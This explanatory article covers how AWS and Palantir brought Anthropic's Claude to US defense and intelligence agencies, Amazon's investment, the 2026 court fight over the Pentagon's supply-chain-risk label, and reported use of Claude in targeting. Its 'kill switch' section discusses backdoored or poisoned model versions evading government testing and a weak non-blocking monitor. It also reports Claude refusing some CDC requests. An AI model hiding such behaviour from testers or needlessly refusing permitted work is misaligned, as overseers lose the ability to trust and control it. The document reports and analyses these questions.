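# Amazon Web Services' role in bringing Anthropic's Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir

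## The November 2024 deal and what each company supplied

In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic made Claude, its family of large language models, available to US intelligence and defense agencies on systems cleared for secret information. Palantir Technologies supplied the software in which agency staff would use Claude, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) supplied the cloud computing that both ran on. AWS's parent, Amazon, was already a major investor in Anthropic.

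Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public-benefit corporation, a type of company meant to serve a public purpose as well as make money. Palantir, which announced the deal, sells software for analyzing large bodies of data, mostly to governments and militaries. AWS, Amazon's cloud subsidiary, rents out computing power, hosts other companies' AI models, and runs separate groups of data centers, which it calls regions, for US government work.

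### What the companies announced

Anthropic and Palantir announced the partnership, which covered the Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 models, in a press release on 7 November 2024. Claude had already become accessible in Palantir's software on AWS earlier that month.

Anthropic supplied its Claude models. Palantir supplied its AI Platform (AIP), which connects language models to an organization's data and workflows, and the environment that hosted AIP. That environment had a Defense Department accreditation for data up to the secret level. AWS supplied Amazon SageMaker, a service for running machine-learning models, and the cloud that Palantir's environment ran on. AWS also held the same accreditation.

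On that description, an intelligence analyst would work in AIP, AIP would send Claude a question and the relevant data, and SageMaker would run Claude to produce the answer. The companies did not spell out this sequence. They wrote that SageMaker "facilitated" the use of Claude and that AWS "supported" Palantir's environment, so it is unclear how much AWS staff did once the system was running.

The release lists five kinds of work for Claude. Agencies could use it to quickly process large volumes of complex data, draw insights from that data, spot patterns and trends, and speed up the review and preparation of documents. They could also use it to help officials make decisions in time-sensitive situations "while preserving their decision-making authorities". The first four are office work that any large bureaucracy does. The fifth is much broader, because many military decisions have to be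 made fast, and the companies gave no example of the decisions they had in mind.

The companies' executives pitched the deal differently. Kate Earle Jensen, Anthropic's head of sales and partnerships, spoke of intelligence analysis and savings on laborious tasks. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, promised "decision advantage" on critical missions and extended the offer to the government's allies, although the announced partnership covered only US agencies. Dave Levy, who ran AWS's public-sector business, spoke briefly about innovation and security.

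As evidence that the combination worked, Sankar cited an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents, built on AIP and Claude, to automate much of its underwriting. This cut a two-week process to three hours. That is a large reduction, if the insurer's case is typical, but underwriting has little in common with intelligence work, where sources may be lying and an analyst may never learn whether a judgment was right. The companies offered no result from a government user, which is perhaps unsurprising a few days after launch.

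The companies also gave no price and named no agency. Palantir appears to have issued the release, because the only press contact is Palantir's and the legal notice to investors concerns Palantir alone. That notice refers to "the amount and the terms of the contract" and to the customer's ability to change or end it. This suggests that agencies would buy through Palantir, though companies often reuse such wording. Without a price or a named customer, an outsider could not tell in November 2024 whether the deal would give a few dozen analysts access to Claude or several thousand.

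### Secret, top secret and the Impact Levels

The announcement centered on Impact Level 6 (IL6) accreditation. The Defense Department uses impact levels to rate cloud systems by the sensitivity of the data they may hold.

Most government information is unclassified, though agencies restrict access to some of it because it is sensitive. The government classifies information if its unauthorized release could damage national security. It labels the information secret if the damage could be serious, and top secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave. Staff need a matching clearance to see classified information, and the computers that hold it must meet stricter rules than those used for unclassified work.

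| Kind of data | Defense Department cloud rating | AWS regions built for it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive but unclassified | IL4 and IL5 | AWS GovCloud |
| Secret | IL6 | AWS Secret cloud |
| Top secret | Outside the Impact Level scale | AWS Top Secret cloud |

IL6 is the highest level on the scale, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024) reports that it covers material only up to one level below top secret. The release addressed both intelligence and defense agencies, but the accreditation it cited did not extend to their top secret work.

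The Defense Information Systems Agency had granted the IL6 rating to only a limited number of companies, including Palantir and AWS. According to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI*, firms that had already mastered the government's contracting requirements had a head start as Washington hurried to adopt AI. Anthropic had a practical reason to work through Palantir and AWS because it had no classified system of its own on which to run Claude. By placing the model in an environment that already held IL6, Anthropic could reach secret-level users without first building and accrediting its own.

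A later court filing suggests how long the other route might have taken. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), part of its lawsuit over the Pentagon's decision that year to exclude it, describes an 18-month vetting process before the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency granted top secret clearances for the company's facilities and staff. By then, Claude had also received FedRAMP High, a demanding authorization for cloud services that handle unclassified federal data, and permission to handle IL4 and IL5 work. The passage cites no Impact Level above 5, although Anthropic was trying to persuade judges that the government had trusted it and had every reason to cite its best credentials. The 18 months cover only the clearances, which are separate from cloud accreditations. Still, a company that had waited to acquire everything itself would have entered this market much later.

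Competitors were also seeking defense and intelligence customers that autumn. On the day of the announcement, SiliconANGLE wrote that Meta had just opened its Llama models to US intelligence and defense contractors and that OpenAI was reportedly seeking deals with defense firms. Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI systems, was offering a version of Meta's model called Defense Llama, according to Axios.

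### Claude on AWS before Palantir

AWS began offering Claude to government customers some months before Palantir did. In June 2024, Anthropic announced that Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet were available in AWS GovCloud and in the AWS Marketplace for the US Intelligence Community, a catalog of commercial software for intelligence agencies. The offer did not include Opus, the largest Claude 3 model.

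The examples in Anthropic's June announcement were mostly civilian. They included better services for citizens, document review, policymaking informed by data and realistic training scenarios, with disaster response and energy grids as later possibilities. The announcement also introduced exceptions to Anthropic's Usage Policy, its contractual rules for customers, so that selected agencies could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. AWS was thus already a channel to the intelligence agencies five months before the Palantir deal.

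In November, Sankar called Palantir "the first industry partner to bring Claude models to classified environments". Claude's earlier availability in GovCloud doesn't contradict this, because GovCloud holds only unclassified data. Its availability in the Marketplace might, because the customers there are intelligence agencies, much of whose work is classified. Anthropic did not specify in June whether a Marketplace purchase would put Claude on a classified system. If such a purchase did, AWS has a fair case for having come first.

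The two accounts can both be right. A catalog listing lets an agency obtain and set up a model, whereas Palantir had Claude running inside a finished product on an accredited system. Sankar may also have thought of AWS as the host and used "industry partner" to mean companies that build on it. The safest reading is that Palantir was first to offer Claude as part of its own working software at the secret level, though it did so on AWS.

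### Amazon's stake in Anthropic

Amazon stood to gain from Claude's success as an investor in Anthropic, as well as through AWS's hosting fees. According to Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly report to US regulators, Amazon invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic in the third quarter of 2023 and $2.75 billion in the first quarter of 2024, both through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Amazon had therefore invested at least $4 billion by the day of the Palantir announcement. In the fourth quarter of 2024, it agreed to invest another $4 billion, and it paid $1.3 billion of that before the year ended. The filing does not give the exact date of the agreement. Amazon also had a commercial arrangement to supply Anthropic with AWS cloud services, including the use of AWS's own chips.

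The November press release does not mention the investment. Axios did, in a single line.

The stake has grown since then, and until the spring of 2026 nearly all of the growth came from Anthropic's rising value. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) puts its total investment through the end of 2025 at $8 billion. By 31 March 2026, Amazon carried the resulting notes and shares on its books at about $74 billion. It bought another $10 billion of nonvoting stock in two equal purchases during the second quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), which drew on Amazon's next quarterly report.

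The most recent figures come from the final prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Date | Amazon's total investment | Value of the holding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | $5.3 billion | About $13.8 billion | Amazon |
| 31 March 2026 | $8 billion | About $74 billion | Amazon |
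| 19 November 2026 | About $18 billion | About $161 billion, without the unconverted notes | Lichtenberg |

At the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic, a stake that would rise to 23.6% if all its remaining notes turned into shares. None of the stock carries a vote, and Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a single share of a special class. Amazon therefore has a strong interest in Anthropic's sales, including those to the government, but no shareholder's say in how the company treats its military customers.

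Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, Lichtenberg reported. When customers buy Claude through their AWS accounts, Amazon keeps a fee. As part of its newer financing, Amazon agreed to make up to $20 billion available to Anthropic in stages, as AWS delivers agreed amounts of computing capacity. Amazon also sells its own Nova models, which compete with Claude. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and that it may struggle to foresee or limit the resulting conflicts.

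These sums cover the whole relationship, and the Palantir deal may account for very little of them. The November release doesn't include enough information to estimate the deal's share.

However, Amazon's shares in Anthropic belong to Amazon Web Services, the part of Amazon that hosts Claude. US appeal courts require a company to name any publicly held corporation that owns 10% or more of its stock, and Anthropic named Google LLC and Amazon Web Services, Inc. in its brief of 22 April 2026. It filed the brief in a case challenging its exclusion by the Pentagon, which was an AWS customer.

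## How AWS hosts Claude on classified systems, and who controls it

Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no vote, but AWS also runs computers on which agencies use Claude, which could give it a different kind of power. The extent of that power depends on how a model gets onto a classified system and who can access it afterwards. The companies published little about this in 2024. More became public in 2026, when Anthropic sued the Department of War (the government's name for the Defense Department since September 2025) for excluding the company as a supply-chain risk.

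The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. Lin drew on written declarations from two Anthropic executives to describe the technology: the chief science officer and the head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. The government offered no evidence against their description, and its own lawyers cited Ramasamy on how the department tests models. This makes the description more credible, but it is still one side's account of systems that outsiders cannot inspect. Lin referred to "third-party cloud providers" without naming AWS. AWS fits that description, given its part in the Palantir deal, but its arrangements may differ in detail.

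### From Anthropic to the analyst

A model like Claude consists mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers fixed during training that determine how the model responds to text. Once the model is finished, Anthropic gives it to the department or one of its main contractors and takes no further part in installing it. In the Palantir deal, Palantir would presumably be the contractor and AWS the cloud provider.

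Cloud providers and the department then test the model's security and evaluate its behavior. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare the results with those of other models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, though it responds to the department's feedback and requests. In a footnote, Lin credited the testing to the department and its main contractors, so it is unclear how much a cloud company like AWS does. Lin also cited no pass marks and no model that had failed, so it is hard to judge how demanding the tests are.

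Once the department approves the model, it goes into an isolated environment, such as one in the regions that AWS built for secret and top secret data. From then on, its weights stay fixed even as the model is used, and Anthropic has no technical way to access them.

In an invented example, an intelligence analyst suspects that a cargo ship is changing its name to evade sanctions. The division of labor below follows the companies' November 2024 announcement, but the details are guesses.

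1. The analyst asks AIP which of 600 port reports might describe the ship under another name.
2. AIP searches the agency's files and picks out 40 reports on ships of the same size and age.
3. AIP puts the question and the 40 reports into one prompt and sends it to SageMaker, inside the same secret-level environment.
4. SageMaker runs Claude on AWS's computers, and Claude produces a list of three likely matches, with the reports behind each.
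5. AIP displays the list. The analyst opens the reports and finds that one of the matches is wrong.

Anthropic would see none of this, because it cannot view the department's prompts. The analyst could record the correction in AIP, and AIP could include it in later prompts, but Claude's weights would stay the same.

To change Claude's weights, Anthropic has to train a new model that replaces the old one entirely. It cannot patch Claude the way a software company patches a program. The new model goes through the same tests, and the department decides when to install it.

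### AWS's direct route to the agencies

In the Palantir deal, AWS hosted Claude for use through Palantir's product. Two months later, AWS was also offering Claude directly to agencies that handle top secret data.

| Date | AWS service and model | Data level | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | SageMaker, with Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside AIP | Secret (IL6) | Palantir |
| January 2025 | Bedrock, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Top secret | AWS |
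| June 2025 | Bedrock in GovCloud, with Claude models | Sensitive but unclassified (IL4 and IL5) | AWS |
| Unclear | Bedrock, with Claude Gov | Unclear | AWS |

The Top Secret launch extended AWS's existing GovCloud offer to classified work, and the June 2025 authorization opened the GovCloud version to more of the department's sensitive work.

The district court found that the department has used Claude Gov, the versions of Claude that Anthropic built for national security customers, since March 2025. The department got them through what Lin called Anthropic's partner platforms. Lin did not name the platforms, so the finding does not establish when Claude Gov became available in Bedrock or what level of data it could handle there.

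With SageMaker, a company sets up a model and manages it as part of its own system. This suited Palantir, which already had a product to put around Claude. With Bedrock, AWS manages the machines, and the customer's software sends requests to any of the available models through a single interface. An agency with its own programmers could therefore use Bedrock to add Claude to its software without buying Palantir's.

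AWS's post on the Top Secret launch, *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, lists two models: an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Amazon's Titan Text Embedding v2. Titan turns passages of text into lists of numbers so that a computer can find passages with similar meanings. An agency could use Titan to find relevant documents and Claude to answer questions about them, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. AWS suggested using this technique to search classified databases. It also proposed that agencies use Claude to draft intelligence reports and operational briefs, and to write code for defense systems.

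The first release was fairly basic. It gave agencies a control panel, a "playground" for trying out prompts, and Guardrails, a tool for filtering a model's inputs and outputs. It did not include Knowledge Bases, AWS's ready-made way of connecting a model to documents, or Agents, its tool for tasks with several steps. AWS promised to add both later. An agency that bought Claude from AWS in January 2025 would have had to build much of what Palantir's AIP already contained.

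AWS told interested agencies to contact their AWS account team and did not mention Palantir. AWS had become an alternative to Palantir as well as its host, and presumably earned hosting fees whichever route an agency chose.

### Who can see, change or stop Claude

Anthropic has the least control over a model once it is in place. The district court found that Anthropic cannot see prompts, change the weights or shut down a deployed model. Anthropic protects its commercial version of Claude with training that shapes the model's behavior, safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. The safeguards in Claude Gov are much weaker. A monitor gives prompts a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic's remaining controls are the training it does before delivery and the terms of its contracts.

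No technical control enforces the limits in those contracts, which Anthropic and the department later fought over. Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". The department's platform partners agreed to the policy, so its limits reached the department through the companies that supplied Claude. Lin did not specify whether AWS was one of those partners. AWS did not mention the limits in its post on the Top Secret launch, though a marketing post would not normally set out contract terms. Lin also did not identify anyone who checks whether users on classified systems follow the policy. If they broke it, Anthropic would probably find out only if somebody told it.

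AWS is in a different position because the prompts pass through its computers. AWS says that on Bedrock it does not retain customers' content or queries, use them to improve the underlying models, or share them with the companies that make the models. It also says that it encrypts the data in transit and in storage, and that customers can use their own encryption keys. AWS's assurances concern only Bedrock, so they do not establish how Palantir's SageMaker setup handles an analyst's prompt. Even with encryption, a prompt must be readable on AWS's machines at least while Claude is processing it, because Claude has to work on readable text. AWS did not explain in the post whether any of its staff could see the prompt at that point.

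AWS could probably stop Claude too, since a company that runs a service can ordinarily switch it off, even if its contract or the government's security rules forbid it to. Palantir could presumably do something similar by cutting the connection between AIP and the model. Lin made no finding on whether either company could do this, because the lawsuit concerned Anthropic. But both would be more likely than Anthropic to be able to shut off Claude on a classified system.

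The department has the most control. It can test a model before accepting it, refuse a new version, and stop using Claude at any time. But neither the department nor AWS can make the next version of Claude.

### The "kill switch" dispute

The Pentagon nevertheless claimed that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, explained the claim in a memorandum dated 2 March 2026. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it believed the department had crossed one of Anthropic's limits. He also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and of hidden biases and back doors.

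Part of the worry arose after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Media reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software, but the district court found that he had identified no step by Anthropic to stop the use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also told the department before the exclusion that the company did not object to the use.

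Michael also complained that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in military operations. He later explained that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for permission to go beyond one of the limits. This would have been awkward for a commander who needed to act quickly, so the department's dislike of it is understandable. But it would not have given Anthropic a kill switch, because Anthropic would have had a say only if the department called, and Claude would have kept running if nobody did.

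Anthropic denied having any "kill switch" in an April 2026 filing in a federal appeals court, according to Axios' *Anthropic*.

By then the government had started to change its argument. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael had said Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. In later filings, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". They warned instead of "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would secretly build unwanted behavior into a version before delivering it.

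Lin rejected both arguments. The claim about switching off a running model was "entirely unfounded", and the government had stopped defending it. As for poisoning, the department tests each version on the kinds of task it is intended for and decides when to install it. The government offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate, and it did not claim that its audit of the Anthropic technology already in use had found anything wrong. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that many suppliers of defense software could try to slip something harmful into an update, and that the government had given no good reason to expect Anthropic to do so.

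Lin's first conclusion looks very secure, since the government had every incentive to describe a back door if it knew of one. The poisoning argument is harder to dismiss on technical grounds, because testers can only observe how a model behaves on the prompts they try and might miss a hidden behavior that appears only in rare circumstances. Lin did not need to rule this out. The statute covered the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and a theoretical possibility that applies to every supplier is weak evidence that one of them is an adversary.

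The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the exclusion under a different and broader law. At the hearing in May 2026, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

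On 25 September, Katsas and Rao ruled for the government. They reasoned that the lack of a kill switch was not decisive, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version. Bot Mutiny quotes them as writing that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". They read the law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. That reading covers limits Anthropic openly builds into Claude, so the government did not have to show that Anthropic would deceive it or could interfere with a running model.

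The majority also had some evidence that such limits matter in practice. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. Lin had described one such case, in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, though, and Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem. The case shows that Claude's training can block a government user's request without anyone intervening. It is weaker evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for national security work.

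The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, so the two rulings conflict less on the facts than their outcomes suggest. Neither rejected Anthropic's account of a deployed model. The majority's point about new versions is also sound, though limited. An agency could keep an old Claude running on AWS, but the agency would fall behind anyone using a newer model, and only Anthropic could supply the replacement.

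Whether that dependence is a security risk is disputed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the law's references to sabotage and malicious functions meant that it covered deliberate, deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked.

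## How the deal was justified and criticised

By 2026, Anthropic was in court over its refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human oversight. These two limits remained from a longer list. When Anthropic joined Palantir and AWS in November 2024, its general rules also banned making weapons of any kind. The companies' executives said almost nothing about limits when they announced the deal, and critics were surprised to see such a cautious company supplying the military.

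### The companies' case

Dave Levy made AWS's case in two sentences of Anthropic and Palantir's press release. He said AWS was excited to offer AI that would "drive innovation across the public sector" and was committed to secure and comprehensive cloud services. He mentioned neither defense nor intelligence, so his statement could also have applied to a contract with a civilian agency. He named no use of Claude that AWS would refuse to host.

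Levy was more open two months later, when AWS launched Claude in its Top Secret cloud. He said AWS's services would "reshape how national security organizations process information, make decisions, and support critical missions". Dave Nolton, who ran AWS's regions, said the launch would give government customers more choice, and neither man mentioned any limits on Claude's use.

AWS mostly argued that agencies should be able to get good models on secure systems. AWS presumably has its own contract terms, but its executives did not use them to justify the deal. Anthropic's rules could still apply to AWS's customers. A later version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers people who use Claude through cloud providers, although special terms can replace the general ones for government customers.

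Shyam Sankar of Palantir made a more military case for the deal. He said it would bring "decision advantage", which means understanding a situation and acting on it before an opponent can. He also promised the government the "asymmetric AI advantage" that he said Palantir's commercial clients already had. He mentioned deploying AI securely but didn't name any use that should be off limits.

Kate Earle Jensen of Anthropic was the only one of the three to mention "responsible AI", but she did not explain what made this use responsible. The rest of her statement was about speed and efficiency, including a promise that Claude would "dramatically improve intelligence analysis".

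Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. On this view, a safety-minded company has a reason to supply democracies with good AI, because the danger depends partly on who has the most powerful systems. According to Scientific American, Amodei has also said that Anthropic will support national defense except in ways "which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

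That exception explains the limit on domestic surveillance. Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons is more practical. He thinks they may one day be critical to national defense, but that current models are too unreliable to run them. Someone could accept his general argument and still disagree about which other military tasks are safe to give to a model that makes mistakes.

### Anthropic's rules before and after the deal

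Anthropic's early rules restricted how customers could use Claude but did not exclude armed forces as customers. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which opened by calling safety core to the company's mission, prohibited using Claude to design, market, distribute or use weapons. The policy also prohibited "battlefield management applications", which it listed beside facial recognition and predictive policing in a rule against covertly tracking people.

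Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June of that year, kept most of this. Unlike the 2023 version, it let Anthropic agree different restrictions with "certain governmental customers" if Anthropic judged that the contract and its safeguards were adequate to limit the harm.

Anthropic announced its exceptions for foreign intelligence analysis that same month. Its examples were fighting human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomacy to prevent it. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons.

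The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). Anthropic's safety levels are sets of precautions that become stricter as models become more dangerous. ASL-2 was for models that Anthropic did not think substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as building a biological weapon, and that could not do much on their own.

By January 2026, the terms were much looser. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the terms that the department's platform partners had accepted, and the government did not dispute this description.

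| Activity | General policy, June 2024 | Government exceptions, June 2024 | Partner terms, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence analysis | Barred, according to Anthropic | Allowed for selected agencies | Allowed |
| Intelligence collection | Barred if it tracked people without consent | No exception announced | Some allowed |
| Cyber operations | Unauthorized access barred | Malicious operations barred | Offensive operations allowed |
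| Weapons | Design and production barred | Design and use barred | Lethal autonomous warfare barred; other limits unclear |
| Surveillance of Americans | Tracking without consent barred | General ban kept | Mass surveillance barred |
| Models covered | All | ASL-2 only | Unclear |

The biggest change is in cyber operations. Anthropic could argue that a lawful military hacking operation is not "malicious", so the new permission did not contradict the old ban, but the effect on the owner of the hacked computers would probably be much the same. Anthropic has not published the date of the change, which could have come at any point in those 19 months.

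Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) states that the company's policy had "always" prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. This is true in effect. Neither phrase appears in the 2023 or June 2024 policy, but both policies contained broader bans that would have covered such uses. The wording makes Anthropic's position sound steadier than it was, because the company had kept two narrow limits while giving up parts of the broader bans. It may have kept other limits too. A person familiar with the negotiations said in February 2026 that the military's existing terms still contained "additional restrictions", according to Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026).

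Anthropic also changed the model. Its lawyers wrote that Claude Gov is less likely than the civilian version to refuse requests about classified documents, military operations or threat analysis.

### The criticism of November 2024

The best-known complaint at the time was about Anthropic's character. AI commentator Nabeel Qureshi asked readers on X to imagine telling the company's founders in 2021 that they would soon be sending their model "straight to the military frontlines". Qureshi described the founders as safety-concerned effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. *Claude AI to process secret government data through new Palantir deal* (2024), Creative Collaboration's repost of an Ars Technica article, quoted the remark. "Frontlines" exaggerated what the companies had announced, which was mostly analysis and paperwork.

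Victor Tangermann of Futurism objected that chatbots leak sensitive information and invent facts, which he found worrying when lives could be at stake. He also disliked Anthropic's choice of partner. The US Army had given Palantir a $480 million contract that year for the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to identify targets. He wondered whether Anthropic was simply motivated by money, since it was reportedly seeking a $40 billion valuation.

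Leaks were probably a lesser problem than invented facts, because Claude would run inside an isolated system built for secrets. The worry about invented facts was well founded, as Anthropic's own lawyers later told the court that Claude can "hallucinate", confidently giving wrong information, and may answer the same question differently the second time. Analysts can check a claim against the original documents if they have enough time, but the companies were advertising Claude for time-sensitive decisions.

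Fortune (2026) reports that civil liberties groups accuse Palantir of helping the government surveil people, and that some of its employees have objected to its work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Palantir has a privacy and civil liberties team, which builds protective features into its products and helped set up an ethics hotline for staff.

Some people concerned about AI safety doubted that Anthropic could enforce any rules. An agency could agree to a policy and then ignore it, especially on Amazon's hardware, which Anthropic could not control or inspect. The later court record supports their claim that Anthropic lacked technical control. Anthropic had offered broader permissions to agencies that kept in regular contact about how they used Claude, but this arrangement depended on the agencies' honesty.

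An Anthropic researcher, speaking personally, defended the deal by arguing that anyone who takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously has to work with the US government, and that trying to keep the government from using AI would not succeed. This is a good reason for Anthropic to work with the government, but a weaker reason to supply any particular tool, since a company can also advise officials or test models for them.

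Amazon attracted little of this criticism. Tangermann mentioned AWS as a partner but aimed his objections at Anthropic and Palantir. The Daily Upside's *AI Startup Anthropic to Partner With Palantir, AWS* called AWS a defense contractor with billions of dollars in contracts and warned that defense work could bring a "social backlash". However, its examples of staff protest came from Google and Microsoft, including a letter from about 200 Google DeepMind employees against military contracts, so they don't show what Amazon's employees thought. One likely reason AWS drew less attention is that it already ran classified clouds, which made another defense customer not very newsworthy.

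### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic's 2023 rules banned the use of Claude for weapons and battlefield management, but an army could have used it to summarize maintenance manuals. Some accounts of the deal nevertheless implied that Anthropic had once ruled out all defense work, and *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* listed it among the developers that had forbidden military use of their models. OpenAI is a better example of a reversal, because it had opposed "military and warfare" applications by name until earlier in 2024.

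Anthropic also says it began building partnerships and seeking approvals for government work in 2023. Its lawyers had an interest in presenting the company as a long-standing friend of the government, but the June 2024 announcement, which predates any dispute, invited intelligence agencies to use Claude.

It is harder to tell whether the deal broke Anthropic's written policy, but the evidence from November 2024 shows no clear breach. The defense is that Anthropic had published its right to make exceptions five months earlier, and that most of the tasks in the press release fit the exception for intelligence analysis. Reviewing documents and finding patterns in data clearly could fit it. Helping officials with time-sensitive decisions might, depending on the decision. Outsiders cannot check whether the agreed uses fit the exception because the companies did not publish the contract.

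This defense is limited because Anthropic wrote the policy, decided which agencies could have exceptions, and judged whether the safeguards were adequate. A company with that much discretion can change course substantially without breaking its rules. Tangermann had reason to call the exceptions convenient.

The critics' strongest point concerned Anthropic's image. The company marketed itself as more careful than its rivals, and its June announcement had emphasised the most benign uses of intelligence work, such as rescuing trafficking victims and preventing wars. Someone who had read it could reasonably have been surprised to see Anthropic join Palantir, which built targeting software, on a project that Palantir was selling as a source of military advantage.

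Anthropic's defenders can reply that people had misread the company. Nonzero treats the idea that Amodei is anti-military as a myth, and describes him as seeing a global struggle between democracies and autocracies and wanting the democracies to have superior weapons. On that account, the deal was consistent with his beliefs. A critic could answer that "safety" then means preventing AI from causing unintended harm while helping a government cause harm intentionally. Many people would not use the word that way, and Anthropic benefited from the ambiguity.

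### From document review to targeting

Anthropic has confirmed that the work grew. In February 2026, Amodei listed intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the military's uses of Claude. The November 2024 release had not mentioned the last two.

Journalists and researchers have reported a larger role for Claude in Maven, the system that had worried the critics. Google was an early partner in the Pentagon's Project Maven but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes Palantir's software as a single map that combines satellite images, drone video, signals intelligence and other data. A user can select a possible target, compare the aircraft or other weapons available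 to strike it, and order the strike.

Claude has supplied Maven's language abilities through AIP, according to CSIS. Other AI models find objects in the images. A former technology chief on the project said language models could help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, suggest courses of action, and find patterns in thousands of detections over time. An unnamed official credited these abilities with a fivefold increase in the speed of targeting, but it is unclear how the official measured it.

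The US attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Three people familiar with Maven, which had Claude built into it, said the system helped to identify and prioritize targets in real time (*Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran*, The News, 2026, carrying a Washington Post report). Commanders can use the combined system to draw up target lists, rank them, review the damage after an attack and produce new lists within minutes, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

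Officers are supposed to review every target before a strike. That would keep this use outside the ban on lethal autonomous warfare, but the protection depends on how carefully they review the targets. Nilza Amaral, a researcher at Chatham House in London, worried that approval could become a "mere formality" if people trusted the machine too much. Klare also discusses the US strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the war, which killed more than 170 people. Whether AI contributed is unclear, and officials blamed human error.

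Claude's use in Maven may plausibly have breached Anthropic's earlier rules, but this is unproven. Palantir's documentation lists "battlespace management" and "target management" among the system's basic functions. Anthropic's general policy banned battlefield management, and its June 2024 exceptions kept the ban on using weapons. Klare dates the merger of Claude and Maven to late 2024. If the military used Claude for targeting that early, and the June terms still applied, that use would be hard to reconcile with them. But Anthropic may have agreed to looser terms by then, and the military may have started with simpler tasks.

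There is less evidence about Claude's role in the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Two sources told Axios that the military used Claude both to prepare for the operation and during it, but Axios could not confirm what Claude did. The military had previously used it to analyze intelligence and satellite images, so it may have done something similar in Venezuela. No Americans died in the raid, but Cuba and Venezuela said dozens of their soldiers and security personnel did.

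Axios initially reported that it was unclear whether the Pentagon's use of Claude in the Maduro raid came through the Palantir partnership. The Wall Street Journal reported that it did, according to SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) then reported the same. A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir about the raid in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied this and said its conversations with partners had been limited to routine technical matters.

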